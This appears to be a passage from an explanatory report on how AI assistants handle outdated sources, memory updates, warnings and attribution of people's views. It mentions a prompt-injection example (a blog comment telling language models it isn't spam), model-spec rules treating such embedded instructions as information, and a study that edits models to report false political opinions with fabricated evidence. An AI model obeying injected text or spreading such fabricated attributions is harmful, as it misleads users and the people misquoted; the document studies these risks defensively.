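A saved memory has no source page to fetch again, so the system has to detect when a new statement replaces an old one. Similarity scores help as little for this as they do in ranking search results. In a test by Yadav with 98 labelled pairs, contradictions were on average slightly more similar to the original statement (0.81) than rewordings were (0.80).

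Yadav's memory system, MemStrata, uses a fixed rule instead:

1. When a statement arrives, a language model tries to split it into a subject, a relation and an object. "The SESSION_TIMEOUT setting is 1800 seconds" becomes *the SESSION_TIMEOUT setting*, *is*, *1800 seconds*.
2. The software looks for an active row with the same subject and relation. If there isn't one, it adds the statement as a new row. If there is one with the same object, it treats the statement as a repeat.
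3. If the object is different, for example 3600 seconds, the software closes the old row with an end date and a link to its replacement, and opens a new one.
4. When a question comes in, the software finds similar rows, drops any closed ones and gives the model the original sentences behind the rest.

The only language model the last step needs is the one that writes the answer. Retrieval took about 2 seconds, compared with 16 to 18 for versions in which a model reordered or checked the results. The system keeps the original sentence because the three-part version loses detail, and Yadav found that this made answers worse. Closed rows stay in the database, so the system could in principle answer questions about the past. Deleting them is riskier. When Murshed had a 14-billion-parameter model edit a memory directly, the model sometimes deleted facts about people whom the new statement didn't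 mention.

MemStrata correctly answered 95% to 100% of questions on four sets of changing software facts, while ordinary retrieval correctly answered 20% to 47%. On two sets of unchanging facts, MemStrata scored 82% and 30%, and ordinary retrieval scored 86% and 30%. Ordinary retrieval lost many points on the changing facts because it declined to answer. When Yadav required an answer, ordinary retrieval gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time, and MemStrata did so at most 3% of the time. Switching off the retirement rule lowered MemStrata's average on the changing facts from 99% to 33%.

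In Yadav's test data, the old and new statements differ only in the changed value, and neither contains a word such as "old" or "deprecated". In an earlier test, the old statements carried an "[OUTDATED]" label. Removing it lowered accuracy by 14 points for retrieval with a re-ranker and by 18 for another comparison system, but by only 4 for the method with the retirement rule. Part of the comparison systems' earlier accuracy had therefore come from a label that real memories rarely have.

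But the statements also had no dates, which put ordinary retrieval at a severe disadvantage. Murshed compared two memory systems that both returned the current statement first for each of 468 questions. One also returned outdated versions below it. Without dates, Qwen2.5-14B answered 32.7% of questions correctly when the outdated versions were included and 98.3% when they weren't. With the year printed beside each statement, it scored 98.3% in both cases. If a memory system has reliable dates, showing them to the model is the simplest remedy. Retiring old facts is more useful when dates are missing or wrong, or when storage is limited.

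To retire an old statement, a system must also recognise that a newer one is about the same thing. On ordinary prose, Yadav's extraction step worked in only about 44% of cases, and MemStrata scored 62%, compared with 74% for retrieval with a re-ranker. In Murshed's tests, a system that matched exact names ranked the current statement first for 97.2% of questions when every statement used the full name, but for only 16.9% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard".

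MemStrata instructs its extraction model to reject preferences, so Dana's "I'd never use it in production" shouldn't be stored as a row that a release note could close. A user's own details are harder to keep current. If a user moves away from Lisbon and never mentions it, Lisbon stays active in memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes Momento, a benchmark in which agents must treat earlier sessions as information that may need checking before they act on it.

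### Reading again before acting

A mistaken read is usually easy to repair. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a system that lets a weaker model search and read freely, because software can delete a bad result from the history. The system brings in a stronger model before any action that changes something, such as editing a record, because a mistake there is permanent. By the same reasoning, before an assistant takes an action that is hard to undo, it should reread the source of any old information the action depends on.

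Suppose an assistant is about to confirm an order using the stock level it read an hour ago. If stock pages have a half-life of three hours, the chance that the page has changed is

1 − 2^(−1/3) ≈ 0.21.

If a third of changes matter, as in the "fast" class above, the order has about a 7% chance of failing. Suppose a second call costs 2 cents and a failed order costs $40 in refunds and staff time. Acting on the old reading then has an expected cost of about $2.75, more than a hundred times the price of the call. The call is worth making once the chance of failure exceeds 1 in 2,000 (0.02 ÷ 40), which at these rates happens about 23 seconds after the reading.

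The result is different if the user only wants to know whether the product is in stock. If a wrong answer costs 50 cents and the reading is ten minutes old, the expected loss is about 0.6 cents, so a 2-cent call isn't worth making.

Both calculations assume that the agent uses what it reads, but it may not. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, even when the agent had seen every relevant change, it decided correctly in only about 40% of runs. In more than a third, it reported the changes correctly but still decided wrongly. The assistant should therefore recalculate the order from the start after reading the new stock level.

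A second reading also takes time, during which the information can change again. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) tested agents that had to click on a slowly moving balloon. Qwen3.8-27B hit it every time when it kept its original click and missed every time when it started over with a newer picture. Starting over worked reliably only if the balloon had stopped. For fast-selling stock, the shop's own software should make the final check as it records the order, and refuse it if the product has sold out.

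## Telling the user that a source is old

After an assistant has checked a source, or decided that checking isn't worthwhile, it has to choose what to tell the user about the source's age. A date is sometimes enough, but the user may need a clear warning, and often the best answer doesn't mention the old source.

### What developers ask of their models

The April version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, lists outdated information among the causes of uncertainty. As a rule of thumb, OpenAI wants a model to express uncertainty when this would, or should, influence what the user does. It also ranks answers from best to worst:

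1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

With a two-year half-life, there was about an 86% chance before any search that Dana's library had gained streaming. An assistant that repeated her claim with a hedge, such as "may" or "as far as I know", would most likely be wrong, and the ranking places a hedged wrong answer below no answer. When an old statement is probably false, the assistant should search or admit that it doesn't know.

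The ranking doesn't show how far apart the answers are, and the decision to hedge depends on that. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, C the cost of hedging an answer that is right, and B the benefit of having hedged one that is wrong. Hedging is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (B + C).

If B is four times C, the model should hedge once the chance of error exceeds 20%. If B is 99 times C, as it might be for a drug dose, the model should hedge once that chance exceeds 1%.

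OpenAI has revised the document several times since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 version clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Users often build outdated beliefs into their questions. For example, a user who has read Dana's post might ask why the library doesn't support streaming. If the assistant offered possible reasons without first correcting the premise, it would confirm the mistake.

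A new version replaced that one on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it asks models to be truthful about what they are uncertain of. It also has a section on how to use memories, earlier conversations, files and tool results. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news article, reports that a model should weigh the benefit of such context against risks such as its being outdated. The article quotes the rule that a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". By that rule, an assistant that has found the library's release note doesn't have to mention Dana's post just because the same search returned it.

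In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases. KIberblick describes an example in which an agent pays invoices automatically but asks the user first if the bank details have changed. This case seems easy because changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud, but it is a useful reminder that the newest information isn't always safe to act on.

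A saved note that a user lived in Lisbon last year is harder to handle. Mowshowitz summarises the advice on context as working it in silently or naturally when possible. That suits a fact that is still true, but if the user has moved to Porto and the assistant silently recommends restaurants in Lisbon, they may not see where the mistake came from. According to KIberblick, models following the new version should also state an assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when a mistake would be serious. Here the assistant can say "assuming you still live in Lisbon".

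Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty when it is relevant and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Applied to old sources, this means Claude should not repeat Dana's claim as a current fact, or cast doubt on Claude Shannon's date of birth because the page is old.

All of this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges, in a line KIberblick quotes, that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

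### Old requests in quoted text

Retrieved context can contain instructions as well as facts, and these also go out of date. OpenAI's Model Spec gives every instruction a level of authority, which determines which one a model should follow when two conflict. The April 2025 version puts tool outputs and quoted text at the lowest level, "No Authority". Under the October 2025 version, a model must treat any instructions in quotations, attached files and tool outputs as information, unless somebody with authority has told it to follow them (OpenAI, 2025). Mowshowitz found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged in the October 2026 version. Anthropic's constitution takes the same approach to documents, search results and tool outputs, and gives the example of a user sharing an email that contains instructions.

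The rule's main purpose is to protect against attackers. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model has to decide whether a blog comment is spam, and the comment includes a message telling language models that it isn't. The rule is also useful for honest requests that are now outdated.

Suppose a user pastes in an email thread and asks for a summary. In April 2024, a colleague named Priya wrote, "Please send Marcus the supplier list by Friday." The assistant has access to the user's email and could send the list, but it should instead report that Priya asked for this in April 2024 and that the thread doesn't show whether anybody did it. The email is evidence of what Priya wanted then, which the user may need to know, but it wasn't an order to the assistant even on the day she sent it.

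If the user adds, "Please do whatever Priya asked for," the request has the user's authority, but it is still more than two and a half years old. Marcus may have left the company, and Priya may want a newer list or none at all. OpenAI advises models to seek clarification when an instruction might be intended but could cause serious side effects. A supplier list can be confidential and an email is hard to take back, so the assistant should ask the user before sending the list.

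Users sometimes give a document authority without saying so. When somebody asks a coding assistant to add a feature, OpenAI expects it to follow relevant instructions in the project's README, the file that explains how to use the code. The assistant should decide how far to trust such text by considering where it came from, how relevant it is and how much the user probably knows about it. A project's own README is far more trustworthy by these tests than a random web page. But its author may have written it for a version that nobody uses any more, and a command that installed the right package in 2022 could install an obsolete one today. The assistant therefore has to judge how old an instruction is separately from how trustworthy its source is.

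OpenAI considers the passage of time in one situation, where a user tells the assistant to follow a web page that an attacker has changed since the user last saw it. An honest edit creates a milder form of the same problem, because the assistant reads a different text from the one the user approved.

Users' own instructions can go out of date too. Under the April 2025 rules, a later instruction supersedes an earlier one at the same level if it contradicts the earlier one or makes it irrelevant. When it is unclear if the user has changed the subject, OpenAI tells the model to lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, while considering the time between messages. Models may find it hard to take that time into account, because Cheng and colleagues found that they judge elapsed time poorly even with timestamps. According to KIberblick, the October 2026 version adds that a model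 shouldn't save a request made in one particular situation to memory as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one.

### Five reasons why search results disagree

An assistant that finds two different answers has to work out why they differ before deciding what to tell the user. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, tested whether models can do this. They took 458 questions from existing collections that tend to produce disagreement and ran each through Google Search, keeping an average of 9.2 results per question. For each result, the models received the web address, title, a short extract, a longer passage from the page, and the publication date if there was one.

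Two annotators independently labeled the kind of disagreement in the results, if any, and then settled their differences. A third reviewed the outcome. The team defined an expected style of answer for each kind.

| Kind | Questions | Example | Expected answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No conflict | 161 | When did the *Titanic* set sail? | A direct answer with no expression of doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | The partial answers combined, without presenting them as a debate |
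| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | A neutral summary of the different positions |
| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | The up-to-date answer, with mention of older sources optional |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | The reliable answer, ignoring the false source |

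These counts reflect the team's choice of questions, so they don't show how often each kind occurs in ordinary searches.

With a plain prompt, the models gave the expected style of answer 59.4% to 68.3% of the time. On questions with a single correct answer, 87% to 92% of responses included it. Many of the failures were therefore in how the models presented the answer, such as placing the right figure beside an old one as if experts disagreed.

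When the prompt stated the kind of disagreement, scores rose by an average of 24 points. Real assistants aren't told this, so the team also had each model predict the kind before answering, which raised scores by an average of 9 points. The models' predictions were right only 53% to 65% of the time.

These averages are misleading for anyone interested in outdated sources. The next table breaks down the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on, the model that did best with a plain prompt. Cattan and colleagues grouped outdated information with misinformation because both require the model to choose one right answer.

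| Kind | Plain prompt | Model predicts the kind | Prompt states the kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |

More than 60% of this model's overall gain came from questions about conflicting opinions. For outdated information and misinformation, the six-point gain amounts to about four questions. The grader was a language model that agreed with human judges 89% of the time, so four questions is weak evidence of improvement. Even when warned in the prompt that some of its sources were outdated or false, the model answered in the wrong style about one time in five.

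The team read 40 of this model's failures. On questions with outdated sources or no conflict, the model often expressed needless uncertainty or listed several possible answers. For example, one response about how many people have visited the International Space Station gave 258 as of May 2022 and added that "other sources" put the number above 260, which presents an old count and a newer one as a dispute. Another response gave 279 as of March 2024 and then listed two earlier totals with their dates, so the reader can see why the numbers differ.

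Asking a model to look for disagreement can also make it hedge more. When Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted the kind of conflict before answering, its score on questions with no conflict fell by almost four points, probably because it sometimes detected a conflict that wasn't there. A developer who adds an instruction to watch for outdated sources should also test the model on questions where the sources agree.

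Cattan and colleagues rightly make it optional to mention old sources, but an assistant still needs a way to decide when to mention them. The good answer about the space station includes two superseded totals that few readers would want. But if the user has pasted in an old page, an answer that ignores it leaves them with two contradictory texts and no explanation. The assistant should also mention an old source that the user is likely to come across soon, such as an installation guide that still contains the obsolete command.

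### When to check and when to warn

An assistant can decide whether to warn in the same way as it decides whether to reread a stock level. It should check or warn when

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the statement is stale, L is what it would cost the user to be misled, and c is the cost of the lookup or the extra words. The rule assumes that the lookup or warning would prevent the whole loss. If it would prevent only a share r of the loss, the left side becomes r × p × L.

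To apply the rule, suppose a reader's time is worth $18 an hour, or half a cent a second, and people read four words a second. A four-word phrase then costs half a cent and a 24-word warning costs 3 cents. Suppose also that a search takes eight seconds of the reader's time and costs the developer a cent, for a total of 5 cents.

In a low-stakes case, a curious user asks how many people have visited the space station, and the assistant has a page from March 2024 that gives the figure as 279. By December 2026 that number is almost certainly too low, so p is close to 1. But a slightly low number does a curious reader very little harm, perhaps 2 cents' worth, so a 5-cent search isn't worth it. Adding "as of March 2024" costs half a cent and prevents most of the harm, so the assistant should do that.

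Suppose a parent asks for the maximum dose of a medicine for a child, and the assistant has a leaflet from 2019. If there is a 2% chance that the authorities have since lowered the limit, and following the old one would do harm equivalent to $5,000, the expected loss is $100, or 2,000 times the cost of a search. A search would be worthwhile even if the chance were 1 in 50,000.

Suppose the assistant searches and finds nothing newer. If the search would catch a real change nine times out of ten, the chance that the leaflet is out of date drops to about 0.2%, and the expected loss to about $10, still far more than the 3-cent cost of a warning. The warning would pay for itself if it prevented the harm in 1 of every 340 cases where the limit had changed. So the assistant should give the leaflet's date, say that it found no newer version, and advise the parent to confirm the dose with a pharmacist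 before giving the medicine.

The statement about the space station is almost certainly out of date, but the assistant only needs to give its date. The leaflet is probably still right, but the assistant should both search and warn the user. An assistant that based its warnings only on a source's age or its chance of being out of date would warn about the wrong one. OpenAI's rule of thumb leads to the same answers, because a curious reader wouldn't act differently after learning that the count is old, while a parent who learns that the dose is unconfirmed should check with a pharmacist.

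L is the least certain of these estimates, because users rarely explain why they are asking. The result for the medicine would hold even if the guesses were far off, but the result for the space station wouldn't. The assistant should search if a wrong number would cost the reader 10 cents instead of 2, and the person asking about the space station may be writing a museum panel that would cost $200 to replace. The decision is probably this close for most everyday questions, so cheaper and faster searches would improve answers more than better-worded warnings would.

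### Wording for a fact

The wording depends on what the assistant has found out. Here are some answers to the question about streaming in Dana's library, from worst to best.

| Wording | Effect on the reader |
| --- | --- |
| "The library doesn't support streaming." | The reader takes a claim from 2021 as current and may choose another library. |
| "The library doesn't support streaming, but this information may be outdated." | The reader learns that there is some doubt, but not how old the claim is or how to check it. |
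| "As of 2021, the library doesn't support streaming." | The reader gets a date, but the present tense suggests that the claim still holds. |
| "In March 2021, a forum user wrote that the library didn't support streaming. I found nothing newer, so check the release notes before you rule it out." | The reader knows the age and type of the source, what the assistant tried and what to do next. |
| "The library has supported streaming since June 2023, according to its release notes." | The reader gets the current answer and can confirm it. |

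The phrase "as of" is clear with a count but ambiguous with a yes-or-no fact. Readers of "279 people as of March 2024" expect the number to grow and understand that the count stopped then. But "As of 2021, the library doesn't support streaming" could mean that the library lacked streaming in 2021, or that the maintainers removed it that year and never restored it. A past-tense verb avoids the second reading: "In 2021, the library didn't support streaming."

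The fourth wording is suitable only after a real search, because "I found nothing newer" would be false if the assistant had read only the results that contained Dana's post. A model that hasn't searched should say so and name a specific thing to check, such as the release notes. A user can check those in a minute, but one told only to "verify this information" would have to repeat the whole search.

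The last wording doesn't mention Dana, and in most cases it shouldn't. If the user had quoted Dana's post in the question, the assistant could add, "The 2021 post was written before the change." This explains the contradiction without suggesting that Dana made a mistake.

Warning the user that an installation guide dates from 2021 does little good if the assistant then tells them to run the guide's commands in order. If the assistant doubts a step, it should say so beside that step and, if possible, give a command that shows which version is installed.

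### Too many warnings

If an assistant constantly warns users about old sources, they will probably stop paying attention to the warnings. OpenAI recognises a similar problem with agents that ask users to confirm trivial actions, since those users may get into the habit of approving everything. The problem doesn't show up in any single answer, and hedging may look safe to a developer because nobody can accuse a hedged answer of stating a falsehood with confidence.

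An assistant could protect users better by warning them about fewer answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose an assistant gives a user 100 answers from old pages, and five contain a stale claim. If all 100 carry a warning, the user might heed one warning in ten and catch an average of 0.5 stale claims. If the assistant warns about only ten answers, including four of the five stale ones, the user might heed six warnings in ten and catch an average of 2.4 stale claims, even though one carries no warning. Warning about all 100 answers would help the user catch more only if the user heeded those warnings more than 80% as often as the selective ones.

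Developers also face pressure from users to cut caveats. In March 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, one of the models in ChatGPT, that reduced unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". These two aims can conflict, because a model that simply hedges less will sound more certain about outdated facts as well as current ones.

*The Guardian* has a simpler solution. It puts a notice above its older articles with their age in years. The notice is short, always appears in the same place and doesn't imply that anything in the article is wrong. Readers can use it and the headline to judge whether the age matters. But because the notice depends only on the date, it appears above a history of the Chevron doctrine as well as old tax advice. A 2025 post that repeats Dana's claim would get a mild notice or none.

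An age label is harder to use in an assistant's answer than on a newspaper article, because the reader often sees only a sentence based on the source, perhaps combined with sentences from newer pages. A single label on the whole answer wouldn't show which sentence is old. A developer could instead display the source date beside each citation, for example "forum post, March 2021". This would give a date for every claim while adding very few words, and the assistant could keep written warnings for claims that are probably out of date or would do real harm if they were.

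## Reporting the views of people who are absent

Even if the assistant gives the date of Dana's post, it can still misreport what she thinks, and she isn't in the conversation to correct it.

### The persistence premise

Suppose an assistant finds her remark, "I'd never use it in production", and tells the user, "Dana thinks the library is unfit for production." That sentence is right only if all of these are true:

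1. Dana wrote the remark in March 2021.
2. She meant it.
3. She was judging the library in general, and not just for her own work.
4. She has not changed her mind since.

The post supports only the first, which is all that "Dana wrote in March 2021 that she would never use it in production" requires.

The fourth statement, the *persistence premise*, is hard to test. Suppose there is an even chance that Dana still holds her view. Suppose also that if she had changed her mind, there is one chance in ten that she wrote about it somewhere a search would find. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that she still holds the view is

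0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53.

The estimated probability that streaming was still missing rose from 0.14 to 0.62 after a search found nothing, because maintainers usually announce new features. But an empty search barely changes the probability that someone still holds an opinion.

Assistants sometimes infer a position from silence. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters reviewed assistants' answers about the news for the European Broadcasting Union. Their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, includes an example about whether Elon Musk gave a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on a Georgian broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. An assistant makes the same mistake if it concludes that someone still objects to a proposal because they have posted nothing new.

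### Four ways to attribute a view

| Form | Example | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dated quotation | In March 2021, Dana wrote, "I'd never use it in production." | She wrote those exact words at that time. |
| Past-tense paraphrase | Dana wrote in 2021 that she wouldn't run the library in a live service. | She wrote something with that meaning at that time. |
| Present-tense belief | Dana thinks the library is unfit for production. | She meant it as a general judgement and still holds it. |
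| View with no owner | The library is unfit for production. | The library really is unfit for production. |

The verb matters as well as its tense. "In 2021, Dana believed" is in the past tense but still implies that she meant what she wrote, while "In 2021, Dana wrote" doesn't.

A quotation preserves Dana's emphasis, including the "never", but the assistant should quote only if it can copy the words from text in its context. If it has only a summary of somebody's words, it should paraphrase. In the EBU study, ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as describing a "stupid trade war". He had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, which probably explains the error.

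Paraphrases can also distort a source's meaning. ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", but its source had suggested that he lacked "preparation". The difference matters because a young politician can be well prepared.

When an assistant leaves out whose opinion it is reporting, readers can't tell that it is an opinion and have no reason to ask how old it is. Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, a claim it had taken from an interview with the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra. In another answer, Copilot credited a claim about climate change and forest fires to the German broadcaster ZDF, which had only reported the view of Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. An assistant would make the same mistake with Dana's post if it wrote that "the forum" considers the library unfit.

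### Checks before using a name

Before reporting Dana's objection to using a library in production, an assistant should search for later statements by her on the same subject. If she wrote in 2024 that her team now runs the library, the assistant should lead with that. Praise for the library's documentation wouldn't mean she had withdrawn her objection.

Dana may also have corrected the original post after the copy was saved, so the assistant should fetch the page again if her view matters to the answer. A deleted post is harder to interpret, because a moderator may have removed the whole thread. The assistant shouldn't describe the deletion as a change of mind, but it also has little reason to repeat words that Dana may have wanted to take back.

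The words may not be Dana's. Forums usually mark quoted messages with indentation or a coloured bar, which can disappear when software converts a page to plain text, so a sentence Dana quoted can look like her own. Assistants also misattribute quotations when the source is clear. ChatGPT attributed the phrase "balanced and fair", about a minerals deal, to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, although the article it cited correctly named the economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko.

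A person who shares a post may not agree with it. *Capturing Stance Dynamics in Social Media* (Alkhalifa and Zubiaga, 2021), a survey of research on detecting opinions in posts, describes the evidence on retweets as inconsistent. One study found that people tend to retweet what they agree with, while another argued that a retweet doesn't indicate support. An assistant can write "Dana shared a post that criticised the library", which is accurate whether or not Dana agreed with the post.

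Irony is another difficulty in the survey, since a single emoji can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Gemini once cited a satirical radio segment as evidence when answering the question about Musk's salute. Arguments made for the sake of debate are harder to recognise because the author may mention that purpose only once, at the start of a thread. Retrieval software often returns a single passage from the middle, so the assistant should read the whole thread before attributing a surprising view to somebody.

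Two people can also share a name, so the assistant shouldn't link the post to a Dana who works for a rival company unless something connects the accounts, such as a profile that lists both. It should be just as careful when describing a speaker. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide to the errors in the study, gives the example of an answer that quoted a "commentator" without mentioning that this person was a cousin of US Vice President JD Vance. Job titles change, so the assistant should give the title that the speaker held at the time.

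Finally, a single post doesn't establish a settled position. Dana may have written hers just after a server crashed. To say "Dana has long opposed the library," an assistant would need several statements she made over a period of years.

An assistant can't run all these checks on every name. When it can't fully check one, it can leave out the name and write, "One forum user objected to it in 2021." Most users don't need to know who Dana is, and if the assistant has misread the post, it won't have misrepresented her by name.

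### Repairing an answer about Dana

Suppose the user asks what Dana thinks of the library, and the assistant drafts this answer:

"Dana, an expert on the library, believes that it is unfit for production because it doesn't support streaming, and most developers agree with her."

Nothing in the post makes Dana an expert, so that description has to go. "Believes" and "unfit for production" go beyond what she wrote, and so does the "because". The draft also repeats her outdated claim about streaming. The agreement of "most developers" seems to come from a single post, or perhaps from a second one that repeats it. A better version is:

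"In March 2021, a forum user named Dana wrote about the library, 'I'd never use it in production.' She didn't give a reason, and I found nothing later from her about it. She also wrote that the library lacked streaming, which it has had since June 2023."

The new version mentions the missing reason because a reader might otherwise assume that the arrival of streaming had answered her objection.

### How quickly opinions change

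*Stance* is researchers' term for the position a text takes on a subject, such as support or opposition. Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2021), in *Opinions are Made to be Changed*, tested how well software trained on old posts recognises stance in newer ones. They collected tweets from 2014 to 2019 about gender equality and healthcare and used hashtags to label each tweet as supporting or opposing, then removed the hashtags so the software had to rely on the rest of the text. In a manual check of 225 tweets, 11% had the wrong label.

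The team trained a classifier on tweets from one year and tested it on tweets from that year and each later year. The table gives its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false matches. The last column gives the score for a version that also learned from unlabelled tweets how people used words in the test year.

| Topic | Same year | One year later | Five years later | Five years later, with updated word use |
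| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender equality | 0.653 | 0.591 | 0.554 | 0.618 |
| Healthcare | 0.664 | 0.590 | 0.542 | 0.616 |

Over five years, the score fell by 15.2% for gender equality and 18.4% for healthcare, and about three fifths of each loss came in the first year. After five years, the classifier was doing little better than guessing. The five-year figures come from a single pair of years, 2014 and 2019, so they are less certain than the others.

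Much of these losses came from changes in how people wrote, so they don't measure how often people changed their minds. The last column shows that updating the software's vocabulary, with no new information about anybody's opinions, recovered more than 60% of the loss. The researchers also didn't follow individual users, so their results can't show whether the people who supported something in 2014 still did in 2019.

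Better data is scarce, as most of the datasets with a stated time frame in Alkhalifa and Zubiaga's survey cover two years or less. Two cover about five years, but only sparsely. The survey suggests that an assistant should be more careful after events that can shift opinion and near elections, when one study found that polarisation increased. For example, an assistant should quickly give less weight to a politician's remark about a war once the war has started, even if the remark is only a month old.

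Given the lack of evidence, one can object to dating every opinion. Most people probably keep most of their views for years, and the dates can make an answer tiresome to read. The present tense is also normal for discussing a book, as in "Hume argues", where everybody understands that the verb refers to the text. It is equally reasonable for a position somebody has repeated recently and often, such as a party leader's policy on tax.

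For a single old remark, though, accuracy takes only two extra words, as in "Dana wrote in 2021" instead of "Dana thinks". Under the earlier assumptions about a reader's time, two words cost a quarter of a cent. If there is even a 10% chance that Dana has changed her mind, the date is worth including whenever a false report would do more than 2.5 cents of harm. Some of that harm falls on Dana, whose colleagues may read that she opposes a tool she now uses. Developers who ask only users whether an answer reads well will miss this harm.

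The assistant should put an opinion's date in the sentence that reports it, because many readers won't open the source. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. When several opinions come from one discussion, the assistant can give the date once, as in "In a 2021 thread". It can usually leave out "but she may have changed her mind since", which readers would tire of first.

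A date can mislead too. "In 2021, Dana said she supported the project" may suggest that she no longer does. If she repeated her support last month, the assistant should give that date instead.

### Public figures and invented evidence

Politicians leave much longer records than forum users, and models learn many of their positions in training. In *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied whether an attacker could change what a model reports about these positions. They took 2,178 opinions of 261 public figures on 19 kinds of issue from OnTheIssues, a website that works out US politicians' positions from speeches, votes and policy decisions. They altered two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to report the opposite of each opinion.

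A reply that attributes a view to somebody normally also gives evidence, so the team graded both parts:

| Reply from the altered model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Doesn't clearly state the false opinion | 0 |
| States the false opinion without evidence | 1 |
| States it, but with contradictory evidence or evidence without a proper source | 1 |
| States it and gives consistent evidence for it | 2 |

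ROME, an editing method that changes the weights in one layer of a model, averaged 0.99 on Llama and 1.30 on Mistral. It often changed the stated opinion but not the evidence. For example, the altered Mistral model generated text stating that Kamala Harris supported an absolute right to own guns, followed by a description of her work on an assault weapons ban.

The researchers got around this by prompting the altered model for evidence, which it fabricated, and then editing the original model again with both the false opinion and the fabricated evidence. This raised the average scores to 1.64 and 1.76. One altered model's output supported a false claim about Harris's views on tax with made-up quotations attributed to campaign websites.

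The scoring suits a study of persuasive falsehoods, but developers would need to adapt it for checking honest attributions, because a reply can earn the full 2 points with evidence that doesn't exist. Cao and colleagues suggest checking that the sources are real and searching for outside confirmation. The edits also damaged the model's other knowledge, which is a second sign of tampering. After ROME changed one opinion in Llama, the score for reporting the same person's other, real opinions fell from 1.73 to 0.08.

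Each record also contains a person, an issue and an opinion but no date, which is a limitation even without an attacker. Barack Obama opposed same-sex marriage when he ran for president in 2008 and announced his support for it in May 2012. A record that lists him as a supporter gives the wrong answer to a question about the 2008 campaign. Opinions need validity intervals as much as facts do. Before relying on its memory of a politician's position, an assistant should find a dated statement.

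### Errors in answers about the news

Two studies by broadcasters show how often assistants misquote people. In the first, which the BBC published in February 2025, its journalists reviewed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. Owen (2025) reported for Nieman Lab that 51% of the answers had significant issues and that 13% of the quotations from BBC articles were altered or didn't appear in the cited article. In December 2024, ChatGPT described Ismail Haniyeh as part of the Hamas leadership, although he had died in July. Press Gazette quoted Deborah Turness, then head of BBC News, as saying that assistants appear not to distinguish between current and archive material.

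The EBU study, published that October, extended this work to 18 countries and 14 languages. The broadcasters put 30 standard questions to the free versions of the same four assistants in May and June 2025, and their journalists rated 2,709 of the answers. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of those answers. The significant issues were poor sourcing in 31% of answers, inaccuracy in 20%, missing context in 14%, and failure to distinguish opinion from fact in 6%.

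The sourcing figure depends heavily on one product. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with an average of about 18% for the other three. This may be partly because the assistants were prompted to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Gemini often responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to anything it had published.

The EBU found significant problems with quotation accuracy in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation. The BBC's figure was 13%, but it counted quotations rather than answers, so the two figures don't show whether assistants improved. The BBC results alone are a more useful comparison, and in those the share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds, even though the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants. The share with problems separating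 opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. The samples were fairly small, with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second.

The 45% figure includes missing links and missing context as well as false statements, though people sometimes cite it as the share of answers that were false or out of date. The EBU didn't publish a separate percentage for outdated information, but it called this one of the most common accuracy problems. The errors below need different remedies.

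| Error | Example | What would have caught it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outdated source | Copilot reported a current bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. | The date of the article |
| Outdated fact | Copilot named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death. | A comparison of the answer's own sentences |
| Altered quotation | Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". | A comparison with the cited article |
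| Opinion given as fact | Copilot presented the White House's account of how it calculated tariffs as established. | The name of whoever made the claim |

ChatGPT and Gemini both named Francis as the current pope more than a month after he died. An assistant has to get a quotation's wording right and also account for its age, because doing one doesn't fix an error in the other. Copilot once cited a 2023 article accurately but gave the wrong number of NATO members because Sweden had since joined.

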